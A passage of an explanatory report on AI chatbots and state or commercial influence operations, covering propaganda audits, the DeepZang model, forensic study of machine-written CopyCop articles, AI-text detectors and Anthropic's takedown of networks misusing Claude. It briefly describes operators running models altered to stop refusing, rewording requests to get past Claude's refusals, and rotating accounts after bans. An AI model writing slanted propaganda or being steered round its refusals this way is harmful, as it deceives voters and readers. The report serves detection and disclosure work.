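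NPR and NewsGuard ran a better-balanced test in July. They asked six chatbots and four search engines one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and left out malign prompts. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). In 18 of 120 searches, the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links.

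NPR's results also depend heavily on the scoring. Only 7% of the chatbots' answers failed completely, but about 25% fell short of a clear debunk. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed the claim about Ukrainian soldiers to *Le Point* and expressed no doubt until the sixth paragraph.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025, ten chatbots | Neutral, leading and malign | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
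| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025, four chatbots | Neutral | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026, Claude only | Neutral and leading, Russian claims | Repeating the claim | 15% |
| NPR, July 2026, six chatbots | Neutral and leading | Not challenging the claim at all | 7% |

Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That objection is fair. Researchers choose claims they already know to be false, so none of these rates measures the share of all chatbot answers that contain propaganda.

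Counting citations gives even higher figures. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned sources in 57% of answers about global conflicts. But a chatbot may cite a Russian agency only to report what the Russian government said. NPR found that chatbots and search engines led people to state media at similar rates.

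### A false story in its first day

A data void can also be temporary. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct in a video. The video was probably AI-generated, and Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

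*AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports NewsGuard's finding that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. The question was whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. "Yes" would have been literally true, since the video did accuse him, but a useful answer also had to say that the accuser was fake.

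Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), dated 21 October, reported that the real person with the supposed student's name had said he was not the man in the video. Chatbots therefore had a reliable source to cite within about a day, in an election that many American journalists were watching. Fact-checkers might take much longer to check a false story about a mayor in southern Moldova.

The case is evidence that chatbots can spread a new falsehood, but not that Storm-1516 planned for them to do so. According to the Council's article, it is unclear whether the operation was targeting language models or merely benefited from them. The article does not mention the Pravda network or give the number of times NewsGuard asked.

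### Why the gaps may be wider in small languages

Judging by the published prompts, these audits appear to have been conducted in English, so they may miss the languages in which data voids are most common. A network that uses machine translation can publish in Latvian as easily as in English, but a newsroom that wants to debunk a story in Latvian has to find a Latvian journalist with time to write about it.

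In an invented example, 40 reliable pages in English discuss a false claim and one Pravda page repeats it, so the Pravda page is one of 41. If a smaller language has only two reliable pages on the claim, the Pravda page is one of three, and if it has none, the Pravda page is the only one.

Fact-checks appear to help models reject false narratives. Abu-Fadel, Morgan Wack (who also worked on the DCWeekly study) and other researchers found that models failed to reject 24% of false narratives that no certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 7% of those that at least one had. Fact-checkers may pick claims that are easier to refute, which could explain part of the difference.

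Training data could also be a problem for languages with less text, because a year of propaganda makes up a larger share of a small collection. After filtering, Bergmanis and colleagues had about 397 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in English, 78 billion in Russian, 27 billion in Ukrainian, 23 billion in Romanian, 10 billion in Latvian and 0.3 billion in Irish. The Pravda network's 300 sites publish 6.3 million articles a year, an average of about 21,000 per site. At an assumed 500 tokens per article, that is roughly 10 million tokens per site. If added unfiltered, one average site's yearly output would equal less than 0.003% of the English text but about 3.5% of the Irish text.

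Chatbots can partly make up for a lack of fact-checks in one language by searching in others. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot had found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish. A Latvian reader could similarly benefit from fact-checks in English or Russian. But this works only if someone has checked the claim, and foreign fact-checkers are least likely to cover purely local stories.

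### DeepZang, a model with an official line

A government that approves a chatbot has a more reliable way to influence its answers than the operators of the Pravda network, who depend on chatbots finding their pages and repeating their claims. In March 2026, Chinese state media announced DeepZang, a Tibetan-language model whose name comes from Xizang, China's official name for Tibet. Xinhua's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026) reported that Choknor, a company in Lhasa, had developed it to work in Tibetan, Chinese and English.

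*DeepZang, first AI model in Tibetan language, unveiled* (Guo and Palden Nyima, 2026), published in *China Daily*, presented the model as a tool for education and public services. The company's chairman also described a political purpose. *China launches 'World's first Tibetan large language model'* (Tibetan Review, 2026) quoted him as hoping it would give users worldwide an authentic account of Tibet and so prevent "the dissemination of distorted ideologies and values".

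The International Campaign for Tibet's *Deepzang the digital propaganda front in China’s Tibet narrative* includes translations of five questions users typed in Tibetan and DeepZang's answers. When asked whether Tibet was historically part of China, DeepZang answered that it had been since ancient times. When asked what "Tibet independence" means, it called the question sensitive and told users to ask for content "in a legal manner". When asked what "Dalai Lama" means, it said the title originated in 1577, then called the present Dalai Lama "a hypocrite wearing a religious mask". The group reports that questions about Tibetan political history and self-immolation protests were blocked.

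The International Campaign for Tibet is an advocacy group that opposes Beijing's policies in Tibet. It selected the examples and does not give the total number of questions, and its report includes no response from Choknor. Five answers are too few to establish a rate, but they closely match the purpose the chairman gave for the model. They look like DeepZang working as intended, unlike the mistakes that auditors looked for in ChatGPT and Claude.

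DeepZang's strongest advantage may be that there are few alternatives. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* describes Tibetan as "substantially underrepresented" in language models, and the paper's 72-gigabyte collection of Tibetan text was the largest so far. StratNews Global's *In Tibetan LLMs, It's Dharmshala's Monlam Vs China's DeepZang* disputes the claim that DeepZang came first, because Tibetan exiles in India had already built Monlam AI. The International Campaign for Tibet says China blocks access to Monlam.

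DeepZang may still struggle to find users. Commenters on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, complained that it was slow, translated badly and cost money, while the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek were free. Switching to DeepSeek might not give them franker answers about Tibet, since Quelle and colleagues found that one of its models usually declined to write posts with well-founded criticisms of China.

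## How researchers showed that models wrote the CopyCop articles

CopyCop, the network of imitation news sites that carries much of Storm-1516's material, rewrites its sources, whereas the Pravda network republishes Russian material with little change beyond translation, which makes its sources easy to trace. Anyone who suspects that a language model did CopyCop's rewriting usually has only the finished article as evidence. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites. They found strong evidence that models had produced at least some of the articles, and weaker evidence about which models.

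### How CopyCop fills its sites

*Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), by Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, describes a network that used generative AI to rewrite mainstream news with a pro-Russian slant and had spread to more than 120 new websites. The group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies over 300 sites set up between January and September 2025, at least 141 of which posed as French news outlets. Others published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

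Like DCWeekly, the sites publish mostly rewritten news, with fabricated stories in between. Of 35 American-themed sites that Insikt Group found in April 2025, 29 had so far published only rewritten news.

Insikt Group concluded that the operators run their own copies of Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, including versions that other developers have altered to stop them refusing requests. One sign was a login page on a domain linked to John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow. The page was for software that people use to chat with models on their own servers, which suggests that he had such a model but doesn't show which articles it wrote. Since no company can see the requests to a self-hosted model, researchers have to work from the published text.

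Icard and colleagues collected the articles that were still online at sites Insikt Group and Viginum had exposed. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 publications of SIPA Ouest-France, a regional press group. Both collections cover the year to 1 December 2025. Several of the researchers work for the press group, whose main newspaper the operation had impersonated, so they have a stake in the findings. However, they have released the propaganda articles for others to check.

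### Instructions left in the articles

The researchers used a language model, Qwen3.6, to check every article for text that looked like a leftover from the writing process. It flagged 238 articles (9%) on 50 of the 84 sites.

| Kind of leftover | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention President Macron |
| A claimed identity | 81 | An author who is an "expert with over 30 years of experience" |
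| Stray English | 42 | A French sentence that breaks into English halfway through |

The comments on the task are very hard to explain unless a language model wrote the articles, because no journalist would tell readers that the source did not mention Macron. The claimed identities came mainly from one website. Stray English is the weakest sign. One of the paper's examples, an invitation to get new posts by email, could have come from the site's own sign-up form. Nobody checked Qwen's flags against human judgements, and Icard and colleagues treat the counts as approximate.

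The most revealing leftover is a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It shows how the model had followed ten instructions. The model had to extract somebody else's article, rewrite it in French, change the wording while keeping the substance and the people, and leave out any mention of other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, write favorably about Putin, and bring up French economic problems if the source did. It was not to add anyone the source hadn't mentioned.

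These instructions conflict when the source is about something else, which is probably why an article about Maxwell ends up discussing reforms in the Ukrainian army. The model marked every point as done except the one about the French economy, which the source had not mentioned, though the model still added some criticism of economic policy. The checklist also shows that a person chose the political slant, the model wrote the article, and apparently nobody read it before it went online.

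Icard and colleagues say the checklist confirms that the operators applied one fixed specification to all the articles. That goes a little far, since the complete list appears in only one article. The notes about Macron in other articles fit the same instructions, but different sites may have had different versions.

### Repeated sentences and missing quotations

Excluding duplicates, nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with at least one other article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the press articles. Icard and colleagues count this repetition as a second sign of machine generation, but copying and pasting also produces it. DCWeekly copied most heavily before it had a language model, and a model that rewrites everything should make articles less alike. The overlap is better evidence that the operators recycled material between sites than that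 a model wrote it.

The researchers also calculated a quotation score for each article, which is the share of its sentences that contain a quotation. The average was .32 for the press and .11 for CopyCop. CopyCop's low score is consistent with the instruction to leave out other media, but it might equally reflect a habit of propagandists in general. Icard and colleagues cite an earlier study of pseudo-news sites that Viginum had exposed in 2023. It found that 35% of the sites' articles had adequate sources, compared with 80% of articles in the mainstream press.

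Other measures supported the same conclusion. CopyCop's articles used more opinion words and fewer names, dates and figures than the press, and scored as less objective on 19 of 20 topics. They were also more negative, increasingly so towards the end. One article accused Macron's government of ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening "an already critical economic situation".

All these comparisons are between machine-written propaganda and human journalism, so the two collections differ in author, purpose and outlet. Icard and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the match between the checklist and the measurements partly makes up for it. The match does help explain why the articles look as they do, but without the leftover instructions, the same measurements would also fit articles by human journalists in a badly run, opinionated newsroom.

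### Identifying the model by rewriting

To find out which model the operators had used, the researchers turned to a method called RAIDAR. It assumes that a model asked to improve a text will change less if the text already resembles its own writing. The score for each rewrite is

1 − *d*/*L*

where *d* is the edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer text. A score of 1 means that the model changed nothing.

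Suppose a model turns "The vote was close." into "The vote was very close." The original has 19 characters and the rewrite has 24. The model inserted five characters, counting a space, so the score is 1 − 5/24, or 0.79.

A single score means little because some texts need more editing than others, so the test compares two collections. For example, if a model made 300 edits to a 1,000-character propaganda article and 450 to a newspaper article of the same length, without lengthening either, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.55. If the same gap appeared across thousands of articles, the propaganda would probably resemble the model's own style more closely than the newspaper did.

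Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, using seven differently worded prompts. Insikt Group considered three of these models the most likely to have written the propaganda. If Llama 3 had written it, those three should have changed it less than they changed the press articles.

| Model | Suspected by Insikt Group | Did it change the propaganda less than the press? |
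|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes |
| Dolphin, an altered Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lexi, an altered Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | No | Yes, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr, built on Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2 7B | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | No, it changed the propaganda more |

All three Llama models behaved as predicted, which supports Insikt Group's conclusion. But Mistral, which nobody had suspected, showed the effect most strongly. Icard and colleagues leave open the possibility that the operators also used Mistral models, or that Llama and Mistral produce text too similar for this method to tell apart.

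CopyCop's articles might also give the models less to change, perhaps because they contain so few quotations. That would raise every model's score, so the results for Qwen and Gemma suggest it is at most part of the explanation. The paper does not report a stronger test, which would have measured how often the method picked the right model for articles known to come from each of the seven.

The effect was also small. The difference in how the seven models treated the two collections accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in scores, after allowing for the other factors. An average over thousands of articles can reveal a difference of that size, but it is too small to identify the author of a single article.

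The method is also slow. Each model had to produce about 35,000 rewrites, at roughly ten seconds each. This took an average of 95.5 hours per model on a high-end graphics processor (GPU), with a range of 53 to 149 hours. Testing seven small models from 2023 and 2024 took 668 GPU hours in total. RAIDAR can only rank the models that researchers include, so a newer or larger model could have written some of the articles without appearing in the results.

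### What text detectors need

Icard and colleagues had thousands of articles and a list of models that might have written them. Moderators and editors often have only one post and don't know which models to suspect, so they may turn to a general detector.

| Type of detector | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Learns the differences from labelled examples | Many human and machine texts, preferably in the same language and from the same kind of source |
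| Predictability test | Flags text that a scoring model finds unusually easy to predict | A scoring model that knows the language, and access to its probabilities |
| Perturbation test | Checks how the probability of a text changes when someone alters a few words | The same, plus more computing |
| Rewriting test | Measures how much a model changes the text | A model similar to the one that wrote it, and much more computing |

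Watermarks are hidden signals that a model adds to text as it writes. They work only if whoever runs the model cooperates, so they are of little use against an operator with a private copy.

Researchers often group predictability and perturbation tests as statistical detectors. These don't need labelled machine-written texts, so they look attractive for languages in which nobody has collected any. But for every detector, someone has to choose the score above which it flags a text. The share of human-written texts that score above this threshold is the false-positive rate.

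### Other languages and short posts

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 detectors on 472,097 social media posts in 22 languages. People wrote about one-eighth of the posts, on five platforms including Telegram and X, and seven language models produced the rest by paraphrasing the human posts three times over. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random machine post above a random human one, which would be 0.50 for guessing.

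| Language | Statistical detector (LLM-Deviation) | Ready-made classifier (BLOOMZ) | Classifier trained on these posts (Llama 3 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Romanian | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Russian | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

These were among the better detectors. Three of the five ready-made classifiers did worse than guessing overall. The trained classifiers did surprisingly well, given that the median post had only nine words on the chat platform Discord and 18 on X. However, nearly all the models that wrote the test posts had also written the training posts, and in the same way. When Macko and colleagues tested the trained classifiers on news articles by unfamiliar models, some statistical detectors did better than they did. An operator who uses a new model to write original posts would probably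 be harder to catch than these scores suggest.

Training a classifier on a related language helps. On Telegram posts, classifiers trained only on Russian scored an average of 0.89 in Ukrainian, compared with 0.81 for those trained only on English. Similarly, Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, found that classifiers trained on a mixture of Central European languages generally did better across seven of them than classifiers trained on just one, though the averages ranged only from 0.933 to 0.967. A small country might therefore share a detector with its neighbours. Translating texts into English and using an English detector is a poor substitute, because earlier studies reviewed by Macko and Kopal found that it led to more false accusations.

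CopyCop's articles present another difficulty because they begin as human journalism. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight widely spoken languages using the F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. In a language missing from its training, one of the best classifiers scored 98% at separating human texts from machine ones, but 76% when it also had to recognise human texts that a model had polished, expanded or shortened. On this harder task, the same classifier did better on longer texts, scoring 66% on the shortest, of about 64 tokens, and 97% on those of about 512.

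Detectors perform worse in less widely used languages. *BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) covered 79 languages and found that systems for detecting false and synthetic content had F1 scores up to 25.3% lower in lower-resource languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that two leading statistical detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, largely failed in 18 languages, especially those written in Chinese, Arabic, Greek or Cyrillic characters. It explains that the scoring models break such text into many small fragments, which makes their probability estimates unstable. However, the paper promotes a rival detector, and Macko and colleagues found a smaller decline. The two studies may have measured different things, since a detector can rank texts fairly well and still have its threshold in the wrong place.

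*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) shows how badly wrong a detector's threshold can be. The study used Kazakh, which has few detectors of its own, and 3,811 human passages from before ChatGPT. One detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of the human passages in the test as machine-written. Another flagged 25.5% of the full passages and 87.6% of those cut to 50 words. A third flagged nothing, whether a person or a model had written it.

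Ozaman then trained a classifier on Kazakh text. It ranked human and machine texts almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but at its default threshold it mislabeled 7.6% of the human passages and 24.4% of the 50-word excerpts as machine-written. Machine texts in the training data were shorter than human ones, so the classifier had partly learned to associate short texts with machines. Resetting the threshold with 391 other human passages reduced the false positive rate from 7.6% to 0.8%. The classifier still detected 98.8% of the passages by models whose output it had trained on, but only 47.1% of those by KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan.

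These Kazakh figures are rough. When Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of the supposedly human passages in the finished collection, only 33 were sound, and some of the rest read like machine translations. Fixing this requires only a few hundred texts that local people certainly wrote. For a Telegram channel in southern Moldova, those texts should be comments from before 2022, because a threshold set on newspaper articles might not suit comments.

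### How a small error rate accuses many people

A false-positive rate of 5% sounds low, but the number of wrong accusations also depends on how much of the text is human. If a share *s* of the texts is machine-written, and a detector catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones, then the share of its flags that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + *ts*]

In the occupied parts of Ukraine, bots wrote about 3% of the Telegram comments that DFRLab examined. Suppose a model wrote all the bots' comments, people wrote the rest, and a detector catches 90% of machine text with a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 comments, the detector would flag 270 of the 300 from bots and 485 of the 9,700 from people. The second row of the table shows a better detector, and the third row shows an imitation news site where a model wrote 90% of the articles.

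| Texts | Machine-written | False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comments | 3% | 5% | 270 | 485 | 64% |
| 10,000 comments | 3% | 1% | 270 | 97 | 26% |
| 10,000 articles | 90% | 5% | 8,100 | 50 | 0.6% |

Real detectors can do much worse. If 5% of texts were machine-written, the error rates that Ozaman measured would mean that people had written 93% of the texts flagged by one English-trained detector and 97% of those flagged by another. Ozaman advises treating a flag as a reason to talk to the writer, never as proof. That advice is for schools and universities, but a resident of an occupied town has at least as much to lose as a student if a moderator mistakes their real complaint for a bot's and deletes it.

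A detector is more useful in the last row's case, where shared servers or leftover instructions have already exposed a site. Most of the site's articles are then probably machine-written, so few flags will be wrong. Checking many posts from one account also helps. With the 5% false-positive rate, the detector would on average flag one of 20 comments by a person and 18 of 20 by a bot. But if it mistakes something in a person's style for machine writing, it may flag all 20. Evidence from an account's behaviour, such as a comment every 36 seconds, does not depend on writing style.

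### Whether the text is false

Correctly identifying a text as machine-written does not show that it is false. Much of what CopyCop publishes is rewritten real news, and many honest people use a model to improve their prose. *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* notes that existing detectors often don't distinguish between true and false machine-written news.

Some researchers have trained classifiers to recognise falsehood directly. *PolyTruth* (Gouliev, Wang and Waters, 2025) trained and tested five models on 60,486 short statements in more than 25 languages. Half were false claims that European fact-checkers had debunked, each paired with a true statement on the same subject. The best model, RemBERT, classified 87.1% of the test statements correctly. Its F1 score for false claims averaged 0.91 in languages with many examples and 0.78 in those with few. The weakest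 model, mBERT, averaged 0.83 and 0.61. These averages are approximate because the paper places Hungarian in both groups.

The larger problem is that Gouliev and colleagues generated the true statements with OpenAI's models, whereas the false ones had circulated in the real world. A classifier could therefore have scored well by detecting machine-written text rather than falsehood. *Lost in Speech* (2026) describes the same flaw in reverse, in tests where a model wrote every false text and a person wrote every true one.

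The wording may also have revealed which statements were true. In the published examples, several true statements are denials, such as that a bank never sends such messages or that a ministry has no such plan. A classifier that had learned to recognise denials would do well on this test but would do badly when applied to newspaper articles.

Even in a fair test, a classifier would classify a claim only by its wording. Gouliev and colleagues found that their models did poorly on false statements containing wrong numbers and on subtle medical claims in Romanian, because these claims were worded normally.

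### Who is behind the sites

Knowing which model was used does little to identify the operator, since anyone can download Llama 3 or Mistral. The checklist of ten instructions doesn't identify the operator either. Its politics suit the Kremlin, but a sympathiser in France could have written it.

Insikt Group assesses that Dougan very likely runs the sites, with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Its own evidence comes mainly from the network's domains and servers. Operators registered the domains in batches and often hosted them on linked servers, and one site used a server in Russia that also hosted several of Dougan's personal projects. *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury have separately linked Dougan to the centre and to the GRU, which reportedly helped pay for the computers that run his language models.

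The strength of this evidence varies. Outsiders can check whether sites share a server, but the evidence of the GRU's role comes largely from reports by American officials and journalists. None of the evidence depends on the wording of the articles, so the case against Dougan would be much the same if people had written them all.

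## Two commercial networks and how a model company found them

The researchers who studied CopyCop had to infer from published articles which model might have written them. A company that runs a hosted model can start with the account that requested the articles. In September 2026 Anthropic described two networks that it had traced this way to private firms, one in France and one in Turkey. Both firms were apparently selling influence as a service, but their customers remain unidentified.

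### LKM Company's invented newsrooms

The first network used a single Claude account to write political articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on and shared the articles.

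Some articles were original, and others were real journalism that Claude had rewritten. The operators had it slant the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. In a hypothetical case, a report about late trains might gain a paragraph blaming the opposition. The operators also moved stories to unrelated parts of the world and left out the original context. Every article had to link to three or four others, which helped the sites rank higher in search engines.

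The network concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Just before Brazil's elections, *Manipulação política antes das eleições?* (Batista, 2026) raised the possibility of political manipulation. But the operators had registered the sites more than a year earlier, and Anthropic does not connect them to a particular election.

The best clues about a possible customer involve the DRC and its conflict with Rwanda. The sites published 318 articles about the DRC, typically supporting its government's position on mineral deals and Rwanda. Anthropic calls this a heavy focus, though it was less than 4% of the output. The network's followers on X are better evidence, because in the first few weeks the vast majority of the fake personas following its accounts had ties to the DRC. Its Congolese news account was also the most popular.

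Anthropic concluded that one or more customers might have a stake in the conflict. It could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government directed the work. It also says the network changed sides according to who was paying, which is hard to establish without knowing the customers. An advertising agency might write for both sides to attract more readers and sell advertisements or links. The effort spent on search rankings would fit that explanation too.

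Anthropic's account includes no reply from LKM. Press coverage, such as Batista's article and PressAfrik's *L'IA d'Anthropic Claude a été utilisée pour des opérations d'influence*, drew on Anthropic's report, so it does not independently confirm the link to the agency.

### A platform aimed at Malaysian voters

The second network's documents advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic says that it found clear links between the network and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and that the company sold access to the platform.

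The operators used Claude to combine census data, election data and millions of voter records into profiles of all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive political subjects. The operators also ran just over a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site published rewritten Malaysian journalism under invented names. It also ran articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with all signs of their origin removed. Other documents, presented as intelligence dossiers, contained false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations.

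A thousand accounts is fewer than five per constituency, so they could hardly have kept up local conversations across the country. They seem to have been used mainly to inflate views and likes. Koh (2026) reported in *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* that a user could set the number of artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's account. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, which came from the operators' own software, and a firm selling artificial views has an obvious reason to display large numbers.

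Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) describes the operation as supporting the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. But according to 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026), Anthropic found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government had ordered the operation, and does not know who financed it.

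The operators also sought a contract with the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the national regulator. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) calls the attempt unsuccessful, while Anthropic says only that it found no evidence of success. The operators presented their platform as a defence against disinformation, which a regulator might want to buy. They may have inflated the prime minister's figures to impress a potential customer, but this is speculation.

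The Turkish firm denied the accusation and said the names were merely similar, DonanımHaber reports in *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*. 12punto calls the firm that replied BBS Teknoloji, which is close but not identical to the name Anthropic gave. Anthropic does not explain how it connected the account to the company, so outsiders cannot tell whether it named the wrong one. The day after Anthropic published its findings, Haizan (2026) reported in *Laporan Anthropic* that the MCMC denied taking part in any of the activities or dealings described.

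### What Anthropic and X could each see

Both networks used fake accounts on X, so the table compares what the two companies could each learn about them.

| Question | Anthropic | X |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operators ask the model to write? | It had the requests and the drafts | It could see only what they posted |
| Were they trying to sell to the regulator? | It saw evidence of the attempt | It would know only if they discussed it on X |
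| Who opened the fake accounts, and from where? | It could see public profiles and creation dates | It has registration and login records |
| Did the prime minister get a million artificial views? | It saw the request and the operators' own figures | It can check its records of views |
| Did real people read the articles? | It could look for public reactions | It can see clicks on links in posts, but not direct visits to the sites |

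X is much better placed to check the million views. If the fake accounts had generated all of them, each account would have had to view the prime minister's posts about a thousand times, which very few real supporters do.

Anthropic says that seeing an operation early often lets it step in before the operation gets going. It says it did this with LKM, disrupting the network before it could build a real audience. But LKM's operators registered its sites in mid-2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had several months to publish. Anthropic caught the Malaysian operators sooner, at least when measured from domain registration, because they registered Malaysia Pulse's domain less than four months before the end of the period the report covers.

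Both networks fell into Category Two of the Breakout Scale. Anthropic found their material on several platforms but no sign that it had spread to real communities.

### The signals that connected LKM's sites

Anthropic says it found the LKM account during its ongoing investigations into influence operations "in the region", but it doesn't specify which region. Several kinds of evidence then linked the sites to each other.

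The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted the sites together. Shared hosting alone is weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated websites may rent space from the same company. But LKM's sites also shared a deployment, which is roughly a single installation of the software that runs a website, and its identifier tied them all to one account. Seventy independent newsrooms would have no obvious reason to share an account.

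Most of the commenting accounts joined X in June and July 2025, around the time the sites were created, and many had AI-generated profile photos. A news site's real readers would have joined over many years.

The third signal came on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The tone differed to suit each region, and numerous X accounts shared the links in a coordinated way. Anthropic does not give the number of sites involved. Suppose that five unrelated newsrooms each published one article on the conflict at a random moment that day. The chance of all five articles appearing within the same three minutes would be

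5 × (3/1,440)⁴

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. That is about one in ten billion.

The timing is convincing only in combination with the other evidence, because it could have an innocent explanation. Dozens of newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency may post its report almost immediately, with nearly the same text. But newspapers normally credit the agency, whereas these sites credited invented reporters and hid their common operator.

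Outside researchers could have connected the sites without Anthropic's help, as Moldovan officials did with CopyCop's Romanian-language sites. But only Anthropic had the requests that showed how a model wrote the articles.

### Tips, closures and shared indicators

Anthropic's own investigations or automated detection uncovered seven of the nine influence operations in its report, and tips led to the other two. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner led to the operator at the Central African radio station. OpenAI, a direct competitor, had noticed repeat misuse of its platform, and its tip led to a Kenyan operator who was using Claude to write political posts. A competitor may recognise an operator who has moved to a new service after losing an account.

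After identifying an operation, Anthropic bans the accounts and builds automated detection around the operators' habits. It also shares indicators, which are traces such as domain names, server addresses and fake account names that other companies can search for in their own records. In the LKM case, Anthropic published a sample of the sites and their matching X accounts and made the full list available separately. X could use the list to find the accounts, and a hosting company could use the deployment identifier to find its customer.

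Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, considers these indicators and the detailed case studies an advantage over OpenAI's similar reports. But indicators go out of date, since an operator can buy a new domain for a few dollars. Anthropic also does not report whether X closed LKM's accounts or whether the sites went offline, and banning the Claude account would not have removed any of the 8,913 articles.

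### How operators can continue after a ban

An operator who loses an account can open another. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news in Bengali for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. The operator used a custom program to request 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of three to four per account.

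At Musser's average of $6.84 to replace a closed account, replacing 29 accounts would cost just under $200, or about 66 cents per story. Musser's average is based on Russian wages, so it is only a rough guide for Bangladesh, but losing an account is evidently a minor expense. The program's fixed batches were a bigger weakness, because every new account would make the same unusual request. Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built its detection around such patterns.

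An operator can also move to an open-weight model. The clearest example in the report is a surveillance system in Mali, not an influence operation. A consultant had used Claude to design the system, but it ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The Malaysian operators may be in a similar position, since they built their dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and presumably still have the software. They could use another model to do the rewriting for Malaysia Pulse.

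Some requests look too ordinary to attract attention. The Kenyan operator had Claude turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 posts that sounded spontaneous. Many of the posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands. Marketing agencies regularly ask for natural-sounding posts, and newsrooms ask for help rewriting articles. A dashboard for monitoring fake accounts could also belong to a company that fights them.

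Looking for patterns across many requests, as OpenAI does, may help, but a company could still ban an honest agency by mistake. Anthropic gives no figures for mistaken bans in its account of these cases. Claude refused some of the Malaysian operators' requests, but operators sometimes got around a refusal by rewording the request.

### What nine selected cases can show

Anthropic identifies nine trends in its influence cases, several of which concern how operators organise their work. Private firms sell influence, sometimes alongside ordinary marketing, and editors add the model to existing newsrooms. Operators also have it write manuals and staff rules, and they store their instructions in files they can reuse for hundreds of sessions.

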